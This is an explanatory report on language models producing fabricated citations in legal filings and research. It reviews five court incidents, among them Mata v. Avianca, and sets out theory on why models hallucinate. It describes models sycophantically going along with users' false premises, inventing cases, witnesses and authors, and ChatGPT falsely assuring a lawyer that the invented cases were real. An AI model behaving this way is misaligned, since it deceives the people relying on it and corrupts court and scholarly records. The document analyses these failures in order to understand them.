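# Fabricated citations in court filings and scholarship: how deference produces them and what stops them

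## Citations, fabrication and deference

A fabricated citation refers to a court case, research paper or other source that does not exist. Lawyers, people representing themselves in court and researchers have all submitted fabricated citations generated by language models. The best-known instance came in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Judges and journal editors have seen many more since.

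A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on very large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that they produce the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. Some chatbots can also search the web before answering, but *Integrity under pressure*, an editorial by Joubert and Riedlinger in the *Journal of Science Communication*, points out that they still cannot reach databases behind a paywall unless the user uploads the text.

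### What a citation does

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court must follow earlier decisions on the same legal topic, a principle called *stare decisis*. Georgetown Law Library says this is why finding cases is essential to finding out what the law is. A lawyer who argues that the law favours a client therefore has to cite earlier decisions, known as precedents or authorities.

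Boston College Law Library's *Reading Legal Citations* uses *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954) as its standard example. The names are the two sides, and the rest shows that the case was decided in 1954 and appears in volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, at page 483. Lawyers call such a series of printed decisions a reporter. English courts also give each judgment a number made up of the year, a court code and a serial number, so that a reader can find it without knowing which book printed it. Anyone with access to a law library or a database can use either kind of citation to find the decision and check whether it supports the argument.

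A reference in a research paper works in much the same way. It lists the authors, year, title, journal and usually the volume and pages. Often it also includes an identifier, a code that points to one publication. The most common is the DOI, which publishers and preprint repositories (sites where researchers post papers before formal publication) assign to each item. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) describes citations as "verifiable links in a chain of progress". An author can build on an earlier result without proving it again because a reader who doubts it can check the source.

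Courts and journals depend on most readers not having to check citations. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court of Justice judgment about English lawyers who had put false citations before the courts, the judges repeated a colleague's remark that justice depends on a court being able to "rely without question" on the integrity and professionalism of those who appear before it. American federal courts tie that reliance to a signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in the US Code (2022), whoever presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. This duty applies to lawyers and to parties who represent themselves, and the court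 can afterwards penalize a signer who did not make the inquiry.

Peer reviewers are there to judge the research. Joubert and Riedlinger write that peer review "is not designed to function as a forensic audit of reference lists", and that a manuscript's named authors are responsible for accuracy. Checking every reference would also take a lot of work, since papers often have between 30 and more than 100, and Bienz and colleagues argue that a reviewer cannot reliably spot a false one by reading the list.

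Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine an invented reference to an article on single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author is a real researcher who has published on the subject. The co-authors have written papers with the first author, and the title shares words with their real titles. The volume fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. A specialist would probably find the reference more convincing than a layperson would, because the specialist knows the names.

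Trust of this kind made sense when inventing a source took deliberate effort. The High Court could point to one English barrister jailed for 12 months over a fake authority. The barrister had deliberately arranged for someone else to put it before a court, and no AI was involved. Carelessness used to produce smaller errors, such as a misspelled name or a wrong year, but with a language model, carelessness alone can now put an invented source on the record.

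### Three kinds of error

"Fake citation" is a loose phrase, and it covers errors that need different checks. The three examples here are made up.

A **fabricated citation** names a source that does not exist. Suppose a brief cites *Dorrance v. Pell Harbor Ferry Co.* as a 2008 appeals court ruling that ferry operators must warn passengers about wet decks, but neither the case nor the company ever existed.

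An **altered reference** points to a real source but contains incorrect details. Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist did publish a paper on reaction times among night nurses in 2014. A later article cites it under its correct title but adds a third author who didn't work on it and attaches the DOI of a study of fish farming.

A **misused authority** is a real source that does not contain what the writer attributes to it, though the citation details may all be correct. Suppose a court held that a landlord must repair a boiler within a reasonable time. A lawyer then cites the decision in a brief for the rule that a tenant with a broken boiler may stop paying rent, and adds a quotation that the judge never wrote.

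The simplest safeguard is an existence check, which means looking up the source to see whether it exists. This catches the ferry case if the checker searches for the name as well as the citation number. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited a nonexistent housing decision called *El Gendi* under the number of a real judgment about whether a charity owed business rates. A clerk who searched only for the number would have found a judgment and might not have checked further.

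Whether a check catches an altered reference depends on what it compares. A search by title finds the nurses paper and raises no alarm, while a search by DOI finds the fish paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, lists 41 references that name real works but give faulty identifiers. In 30 of them, the identifier leads to a different work. Not every altered reference comes from a language model. The same audit found a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden credited to "Jo, A.". The feature's illustrator is Paweł Jońca, so the error more likely came from software that harvested the credits badly.

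Checking that a source exists doesn't show whether it has been misused, so somebody has to read it. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that a lookup can often expose an invented reference in a research paper, but that distortions and overgeneralisations of real papers are harder to detect automatically. They cite a 2015 systematic review by Jergas of quotation errors in medical papers, which put the total error rate at 25.4% and the rate of major errors at 11.9%. Individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%. Those figures predate chatbots, so a misrepresented source is much weaker evidence of AI use than an invented one.

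A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. Naddaf and Quill describe genuine references that an automated tool had flagged, in some cases because it mishandled a journal's citation style. They could not determine whether other flagged references, to regional journals in languages other than English, were real. Bienz and colleagues had to check references to earlier versions of preprints by hand, because a preprint's title and authors can change between versions. A reference that an automated search of scholarly indexes cannot find is best called "unmatched" until a person has looked into it.

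Researchers also differ on whether an altered citation counts as fabricated, which affects their totals. Bienz and colleagues use the term "mysterious citation" both for works they could find no trace of and for real works with rephrased titles. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a citation of a well-known paper with an altered title and a changed first name for its lead author does not count as fabricated. In the biomedical audit covered in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a reference counted as fabricated if it appeared in none of four databases, while a findable work with a wrong identifier counted only as a reference error. Two studies could therefore report different totals for the same reference list without either being wrong.

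### Deference, in three directions

Deference here means accepting what another party supplies without checking it. A fabricated citation can pass through three such acts before entering the record, and a hypothetical example shows how they connect.

A tenant's lawyer half remembers a decision from law school and asks a chatbot for "the 2016 appeal where Judge Harlow dissented on retaliatory eviction". Judge Harlow never wrote such a dissent, so the request contains what the literature calls a false premise. The model could say that it knows of no such dissent, but it returns a case name, a reporter volume, a page and two sentences summarising Judge Harlow's reasoning. This deference to the user is part of a broader tendency that researchers call sycophancy, which means going along with a user's stated or implied beliefs even when this makes the answer less accurate.

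The lawyer reads the answer, sees the right judge, year and topic, and puts the case in the brief. This is deference of the user to the model. The details that make the answer look right are the ones the lawyer typed in from memory, so seeing them in the answer only looks like independent confirmation.

The lawyer then signs the filing. The judge sees a properly formed citation above the signature of someone who had a professional duty to check it, and has no particular reason to doubt it. Here the institution defers to the signer, as a journal does to its authors. A vague recollection has become a full reference and then a representation to a court, gaining authority at each step without anyone adding evidence.

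In practice the chain can be longer, because a trainee may do the research and a senior lawyer may sign the filing. That is why the High Court held in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or are relying on someone else's. The people in the chain also differ in what they can check. Lawyers have databases and the training to use them, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that litigants without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's answers, may not know that it makes errors, and may have no other source of advice.

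Chains can also be shorter. A user may ask an open question, with no premise in it, and still get an invented case. Bienz and colleagues note that services such as Google Scholar can list a false reference once it is in print, and a later author who never used a chatbot may copy it in good faith. The model's deference to the user is therefore one possible start to the chain, but how often the chain starts there is unknown.

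### Partial recall

Partial recall is the part of a source that a user half remembers and passes on, such as a name, a year, a topic or a supposed holding (the point of law that a case decided). This is what the lawyer gave the chatbot. Partial recall comes in three forms, which *Brown v. Board of Education* can illustrate.

A user's recall of a case may be *correct but incomplete*. For example, the user remembers a Supreme Court decision from the 1950s on school segregation, with a party named Brown, but not the citation. Recall may be *partly wrong*, as when the user has the right case but asks for a passage from the dissent, and the decision was unanimous. Or it may be *wholly false*, as when the user is sure that the Supreme Court extended *Brown* to private swimming clubs in 1957. That decision is invented for this example, and no real one matches the description. Partly wrong and wholly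 false recall both put a false premise into the request.

A correct detail from a half-remembered source narrows the possibilities and may lead the model to the real source, especially a famous one, so remembering more does not necessarily lead the model to invent more. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that AI tools may be useful for reminding them of material they already know well enough to recognise, but are badly suited to researching unfamiliar points that they have no means of checking. Partial recall falls between the two. The user knows enough to ask a specific question, and perhaps enough to find the answer familiar, but not always enough to tell a real case from an invented one.

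A wrong detail should have the opposite effect, because if no real source fits the description, a model that sticks to it has to misdescribe a real source or make one up. But the model might also notice the conflict and correct the user, and then the wrong detail would do no harm. We can't tell which effect is larger by reasoning alone. Someone has to give the same model the same request with the detail omitted, correct, and wrong, and count how often each outcome occurs.

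The first question here is therefore how much partial recall drives fabrication, and the second is which safeguards work. A safeguard can act on any of the three kinds of deference: a model can decline to supply a reference it cannot support, a user can look the source up, and a court or journal can check before it accepts. There are many rules and warnings telling people to do these things, but their existence is not evidence that they reduce the number of false citations. The High Court remarked in *Ayinde* that there was "no shortage of professional guidance" on the risks of using AI for legal research. The Bar Council had published a warning to barristers in January 2024, almost a year and a half before the judgment.

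## What lawyers and scholars had asked the model to do

The tenant's lawyer in the earlier example half remembered a dissent and asked a chatbot to find it. To see whether real incidents start that way, we need to know what the people involved typed. News reports usually leave this out, but court files sometimes include it, because a judge who finds an invented case tends to demand an explanation, which the lawyer may have to give under oath.

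In five cases from 2023 to 2026, users asked for quite different things. Four of the users were lawyers, and the fifth was a Stanford professor. The evidence of what they asked for ranges from a saved chat history to a lawyer's own account.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's side wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or tolled, that period.

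Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took to be "like a super search engine". He later attached his chat history to a sworn declaration, and the judge quoted five of the research prompts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

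Schwartz testified that he began by asking for broad legal guidance and then narrowed his questions. The chat history shows that he took a side from the start. His first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT gave general descriptions of the treaty, time limits and bankruptcy law, and cited no cases. It wrote that the matter depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then that a bankruptcy filing does pause the time limit.

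ChatGPT invented cases when he asked it for legal authority. He told it to "provide case law in support" of the same claim. He also typed "show me specific holdings in federal cases" in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and then "show me more cases". In another prompt he asked for cases in which the Convention had allowed such a pause. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

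None of these prompts names a case. Schwartz gave the model a legal conclusion and the assumption that federal courts had already reached it. That assumption was at best unsupported. Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata had cited no existing authority for it. Castel found that, of the real decisions in the filing, only one and part of another supported the points Schwartz had cited them for.

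The invented decisions closely matched the request. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling by a federal appeals court, discussed how a bankruptcy affects the Convention's time limit, which was what Schwartz wanted to know. He had also asked for a bankrupt airline, and *Miller v. United Airlines* mentioned a bankruptcy petition by United in December 1992. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time and noted that the airline appears to have filed in 2002.

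The text of *Varghese* also contained the other two kinds of error. It cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, as a 2008 appeals court ruling. It cited *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* correctly but attributed to it a passage about the purpose of the Montreal Convention that the decision does not contain.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he filed excerpts that had also come from ChatGPT. On 4 May Castel ordered him to explain why the court should not penalize him. On 25 May the lawyers first admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

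With that admission came the best-known part of the story. Schwartz submitted smartphone screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. (Researchers have since tested models on questions of this kind.)

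Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he questioned ChatGPT. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had done so before the cases, or the excerpts, went to the court. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. If the later account is right, ChatGPT's assurance played no part in his decision to cite *Varghese*. Castel did not settle on a date, but he treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith, along with Schwartz's admission that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it.

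On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

### Adding references to a draft

Rudwin Ayala represented the plaintiffs in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a product-liability suit in federal court in Wyoming over a fire whose cause was disputed. He already had a draft of his motions in limine, which ask a judge before trial to keep certain evidence from the jury. He uploaded the draft to MX2.law, an AI platform that was apparently in-house at his firm, Morgan & Morgan.

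Three of Ayala's prompts appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025). In one, he asked the model to "add to this Motion in Limine Federal Case law from Wyoming" setting out the requirements for such motions. In another, he wrote "add more case law regarding motions in limine". In the longest, he asked for a new paragraph arguing that the jury should hear no suggestion that a discarded cigarette started the fire, because there was no evidence that one had. He also asked for supporting case law from the federal court in Wyoming. Ayala made other "similar requests", which the judge did not quote. The motions he filed in January 2025 cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

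The two shorter prompts contain no mistake that could have misled the model. Federal judges routinely rule on motions in limine, so real decisions exist on what such a motion requires. Ayala could probably have found them himself, since the judge noted that his other filings in the case appeared to cite real decisions, many with Westlaw numbers. In the cigarette prompt, Ayala took one side of a factual dispute, but he did not claim to remember a case about cigarettes or anything else.

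The defence lawyers had suspected ChatGPT. They gave the court a screenshot in which ChatGPT identified one of the nonexistent cases, although Ayala had used a different system. The judge suggested that ChatGPT might have drawn on something the defence lawyers had typed earlier in the conversation, but it was unclear whether the screenshot showed the whole conversation.

According to the AI Incident Database, the court fined Ayala $3,000 and withdrew its permission for him to appear in the case. It fined two other lawyers, whose signatures were on the motions, $1,000 each.

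The draft in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a free-speech challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, had a more literal gap. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave the state an expert declaration in November 2024. It cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The declaration placed one invented article, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", in a real journal and gave a link that did not work, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*.

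Hancock explained the errors in a second sworn declaration, which the law firm Dechert (2024) summarised. He had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into paragraphs. He had typed "[cite]" where a reference belonged, as a reminder to himself. GPT-4o filled in the references, and he did not notice.

Hancock knew and agreed with the three statements that needed references, according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), and he had meant to support one of them with an article of his own. He told the model nothing about that article. If he had typed his own name and the year, GPT-4o might have cited the right article or an altered version of it. Instead, he gave it only a claim about deepfakes and a placeholder for the citation.

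Hancock says the errors arose during drafting. Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) reports that he had also used GPT-4o earlier, to survey the literature. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* adds that he built his list of citations with both GPT-4o and Google Scholar. An invented article could have entered at that stage too, so the placeholder explanation depends on Hancock remembering the order of events correctly.

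### A real article and a real trial

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over its use of song lyrics in training. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, filed a declaration in April 2025 that cited a real journal article to support her choice of margin of error. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, had asked Claude for a properly formatted legal citation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025).

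*Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the footnote, which credits Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with an article called "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". No such article exists, and the music companies first told the court that it was an AI invention whose supposed authors had never worked together. But the footnote's link leads to the article Chen meant, which has a different title and different authors, so this report calls the citation an altered reference.

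Fortune (2025) reported that the citation had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, and that Claude had supplied a false author and title. This makes Claude's output sound more accurate than it was, because Dukanovic (2025) told the court in *Dukanovic Decl*, her sworn account of the error, that the legal team had corrected the volume and page numbers itself. The team also clicked the link, reviewed the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's point, she said, but did not notice that the title and authors in the footnote were wrong.

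The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic's lawyers called it an honest citation mistake. The music companies replied in *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that nobody disputed that a sworn declaration had contained Claude's hallucinations. According to a copy of the ruling on Libertarian Guide, the court considered the issue serious, though less so than it had first appeared, and noted that the lawyers had used Claude to format at least three citations.

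Nothing in the accounts of the request suggests that Dukanovic gave Claude any false information. A reference can therefore be wrong even when the user supplies correct information. The correct information did make the error easier to correct, because readers could still follow the link to the right article.

The most recent case involved invented testimony. Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Sandoval, convicted by a jury of killing his wife, in an appeal to the New Mexico Supreme Court. Aarons told Reuters that he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial when he took on the appeal (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). He admitted to the court that he had used it to prepare his opening brief.

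The brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. The court's order, which Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes in detail, also lists three other witnesses to whom the brief attributed false testimony, some of it about threats from the defendant. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) describes these three as invented too, but the order lists them separately from the fabricated witnesses. The brief also misrepresented two real decisions by the court to which it was submitted.

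Aarons told the justices that he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". He also said that he had not checked the summary against the transcript, according to Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*. The accounts do not make clear whether he gave ChatGPT the whole transcript, part of it or only a description of the case. If he uploaded all of it, ChatGPT added witnesses to a record that it had. Otherwise, he was asking it to summarize a record that it did not have in full, which is much closer to asking for a story.

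In September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000. It also threw out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender for Sandoval.

### Five types of request

We can sort these requests by what the user wanted from the model.

In an *open search*, the user names a subject and asks what authorities exist. In a request for *support*, the user states a conclusion and asks for authorities that agree with it. *Filling a gap* means giving the model a draft with something missing. *Completing or formatting* starts from a source the user has already identified, and *polishing or summarising* starts from material the user wants in another form.

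| Type of request | Example | What the user supplied | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | Ayala's two prompts about the rules for motions in limine | A subject and a court | Yes, as far as it went |
| Support for a proposition | Schwartz's prompts about bankruptcy; Ayala's prompt about the cigarette | A legal or factual claim that helped the client | Schwartz's was unsupported; Ayala's was in dispute |
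| Filling a gap in a draft | Hancock's "[cite]" placeholders | Statements that needed references | He believed so |
| Completing or formatting a known source | Dukanovic's request for a formatted citation | A real article | Yes |
| Polishing or summarising | Aarons's request for a summary of the trial | A real trial, but possibly not its transcript | The trial took place; what else he supplied is unclear |

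These types of request overlap. All of Ayala's prompts also asked the model to fill gaps in a draft, since he had uploaded the motions and wanted the cases put into them. Hancock's request was partly for polishing, because he wanted his bullet points turned into prose. None of the five cases is purely an open search, in which someone asks a general question before deciding what to argue. Schwartz said he had started that way, but his first recorded prompt began with "argue".

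The types of request also differ in how much the model must supply. Dukanovic needed only the details of one existing article, in a standard order. Ayala needed whole cases, with names, courts and years. Aarons needed an account of what many people had said at a trial. The errors were roughly in proportion to those amounts. Claude got a real article's title and authors wrong, while MX2.law produced eight cases that did not exist and ChatGPT added four people to a murder trial. Five incidents involving different programs cannot establish a pattern, but it makes sense that a model asked to supply more detail would have more opportunity to invent it.

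False premises were also uncommon in these requests. Only Schwartz clearly assumed something about existing authority that nobody could support. Ayala's cigarette prompt rested on a disputed view of the evidence, but his prompts about the general rules were sound. Dukanovic had the right article. Correcting the user's beliefs would therefore have prevented few of these errors.

### How much partial recall is in the record

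Court orders quote the requests in two of the five cases, *Mata* and *Wadsworth*. The evidence is better in *Mata*, because Castel had the chat history as well as Schwartz's testimony. In *Wadsworth*, the judge took the quoted prompts from Ayala's response to the court, which summarised the rest. The accounts of Hancock's declaration in *Kohls* quote the placeholder but only describe the rest of the request. The accounts of *Concord* and the New Mexico appeal only describe what the lawyer asked for.

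None of the five involves partial recall in the strict sense. Schwartz and Ayala wanted cases they had never seen. Dukanovic had an identified article, so she did not need to remember it. Aarons wanted a summary of a trial.

Hancock comes closest. He remembered a real article he had written but gave the model no details of it, whereas the tenant's lawyer gave it a wrong detail. In Hancock's case, including some of what he remembered might have helped.

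When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*, he was repeating a case name that ChatGPT had invented. His question can look like partial recall because he supplied the name, but he remembered nothing about the case from any other source.

The absence of partial recall from these five cases does not show that it rarely matters. Even if the cases were a random sample of all fabricated citations in court, finding none that involved partial recall would be compatible with a true share of about 45%. At that share, the chance that all five cases would lack it is 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5%. The cases are also not a random sample, since this report includes them because they show different kinds of request and because someone explained what had happened.

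### Why court cases cannot give a rate

Sanctions orders can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out almost all the successes, whether or not the lawyer's request included partial recall. If a lawyer half remembers a case, asks a chatbot and gets the right one, the brief cites a real decision and nobody asks how the lawyer found it. A chatbot's mistake also goes unrecorded if the lawyer notices it before filing.

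Even reports of failures often omit the prompt. In the Second Circuit case *Park v. Kim*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to supply citations for a reply brief, and one of the cases did not exist, according to Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts*. That description fits both an open search and a request for cases supporting a particular point. A Georgia prosecutor admitted using AI to draft briefs in a murder case and the trial court's order denying a new trial. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* describes the filings and the suspension that followed. The prosecutor's admission doesn't establish whether the prompts named any cases.

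Courts have little reason to ask for more detail about the prompts. In *Wadsworth*, the judge found a violation of Rule 11 because nobody disputed that the lawyers had cited fake cases in a signed motion, and the prompts made no difference to that finding. The plaintiffs first said, in *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2025), that the firm's AI platform had "hallucinated" the cases while assisting their lawyer. The court learned of Ayala's prompts three days later, when the lawyers filed their individual responses.

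People also explain themselves differently when a judge may punish them. Schwartz swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing he admitted that his only other research had been a failed attempt to use Fastcase and a check there of two of ChatGPT's cases. In *United States v. Hayes*, a lawyer called fake citations an "inadvertent citation error". The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming contrasted that lawyer's conduct with the openness of the lawyers in *Wadsworth*.

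Dukanovic's explanation helped her firm by making the error look clerical, but the link in the footnote supports it. Hancock's explanation, that he forgot to replace a placeholder, also helped him, because it sounds better than asking a chatbot to find evidence for something he had already decided to say. Readers can't check his account as easily.

This incentive might also affect how often partial recall appears in the record. Its absence from these five accounts is slight evidence that it didn't happen, because a lawyer who had half remembered a real case would have a fairly good excuse and might be expected to mention it. But a lawyer might equally prefer to blame the software and not mention a faulty memory, and after several weeks might not remember which details came from the chatbot.

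## How a language model composes a reference that does not exist

Few of those requests contained anything false, but the models still invented sources or got the details of real ones wrong. Following a single reference as a model writes it helps show why.

### One piece at a time

Without a search tool, a language model has no catalogue of publications to consult. It uses the request and the text it has written so far to give every possible next piece of text a probability, adds one of the likelier pieces, and repeats. It makes dozens of these choices to produce a reference, and nothing in the process checks the result against a real publication.

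For *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume, issue and page numbers. No such article exists. Niimi traced some of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal to different real publications. GPT-4.1 had made up the rest of the title and the numbers.

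We can't see the model's individual choices, but they probably went like this. The request was for a marketing reference with the author first, so a marketing researcher's surname was a likely opening. After a surname, a comma and an initial are almost certain. More surnames from the same field followed, then a year in brackets. Because RFM was in the request, a title beginning with "RFM" was likely, and the subtitle and journal had to fit it. Finally, the model added volume and page numbers because journal references have them. Each choice was reasonable given the ones before it, but no step required all the parts to belong to one article.

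Once a model writing piece by piece has produced a surname, it must finish a reference beginning with that surname. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this way of writing doesn't account for the whole problem, because any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of predictions of the next piece, which makes the two statistically equivalent. They allow that committing early may cause trouble for real models with limited computing power. But writing piece by piece mainly explains how an invented reference comes together, not why the model gives false details such high probabilities.

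### Why the form is right and the facts are wrong

A model learns what a reference looks like from every reference list in its training text, but it sees the details of a particular paper only when somebody mentions that paper. It therefore gets far more practice at the form of a reference than at the details of any one paper.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references on 20 computer science topics. Among the 81 that matched a real paper, the details were more accurate the more often the paper had been cited (the correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75). Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word. Niimi could not observe how often each paper appears in the training text, so citation counts are only a stand-in for that frequency.

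Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models generate roughly 108,000 computer science references in eight citation styles. The error rate for any part of the reference varied by less than four percentage points across styles, which suggests that models handle format separately from facts. This was a weak test, though, because the models had to return every reference in the same five labelled fields, whatever the style.

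A model that has learned only part of a paper's record can invent the rest, including the names of co-authors. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a reference that had been removed from a passage in a medical paper. When a model named a real paper but got the authors wrong, it typically had the first author right and invented the others. One likely reason is that later papers often shorten the list to the first name and "et al.", so the first author's name appears near the subject much more often than the co-authors' names. The model still has to produce a list of normal length, and the most likely names to fill it are other surnames from the field.

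Niimi also found that models learn titles and first authors earliest, and concluded that they hardly learn publication years at all. The conclusion about years is harder to accept, because Topaz and colleagues found the right year in 95.8% of the references that led to a real paper, and in Chen and colleagues' much larger sample the models did about as well on years as on titles.

A fabricated reference looks real because the model chose each part for being plausible in its place, so a reader who checks only whether each part is plausible will find nothing wrong. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the usual patterns. A model pairs a real journal or conference with a title that never appeared there, or combines real surnames from the field into a group that never wrote together. Some titles paraphrase real ones closely enough to seem familiar. The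 invented mental health article that Naddaf and Quill examined fits these patterns well.

### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts are harder to learn, and Kalai and Vempala worked out a minimum for how often a model should get them wrong. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch. They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model's probabilities match the frequencies of real text.

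Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The chance that the next such statement will be new to the model is then also about 20%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training text. It cannot tell which of those are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore go to false statements, even though the training text contained no errors.

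Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the total probability it gives to its more confident answers with how often those answers occur in real text.

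With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 8%, so the bound is close to the singleton rate only when there is a lot of data.

This theory, probably the best-known account of why models hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods), does not explain most invented references, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Most references should therefore occur more than once in the training text, and the bound does not force a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store much besides article titles. A routine trial court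 order that nobody has cited since might be closer to the birthday case.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a broader result that does cover references. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. The model's error rate when writing must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the corrections are small, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false. So a model will invent references if its probabilities don't separate real ones from well-formed fakes. The result doesn't explain why the model fails to separate them.

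Both results apply to a base model, the product of the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and to decline some of them, which can make it less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it gave only answers from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

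### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The later training does not teach models to admit that they lack a reference, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while declining is worth nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

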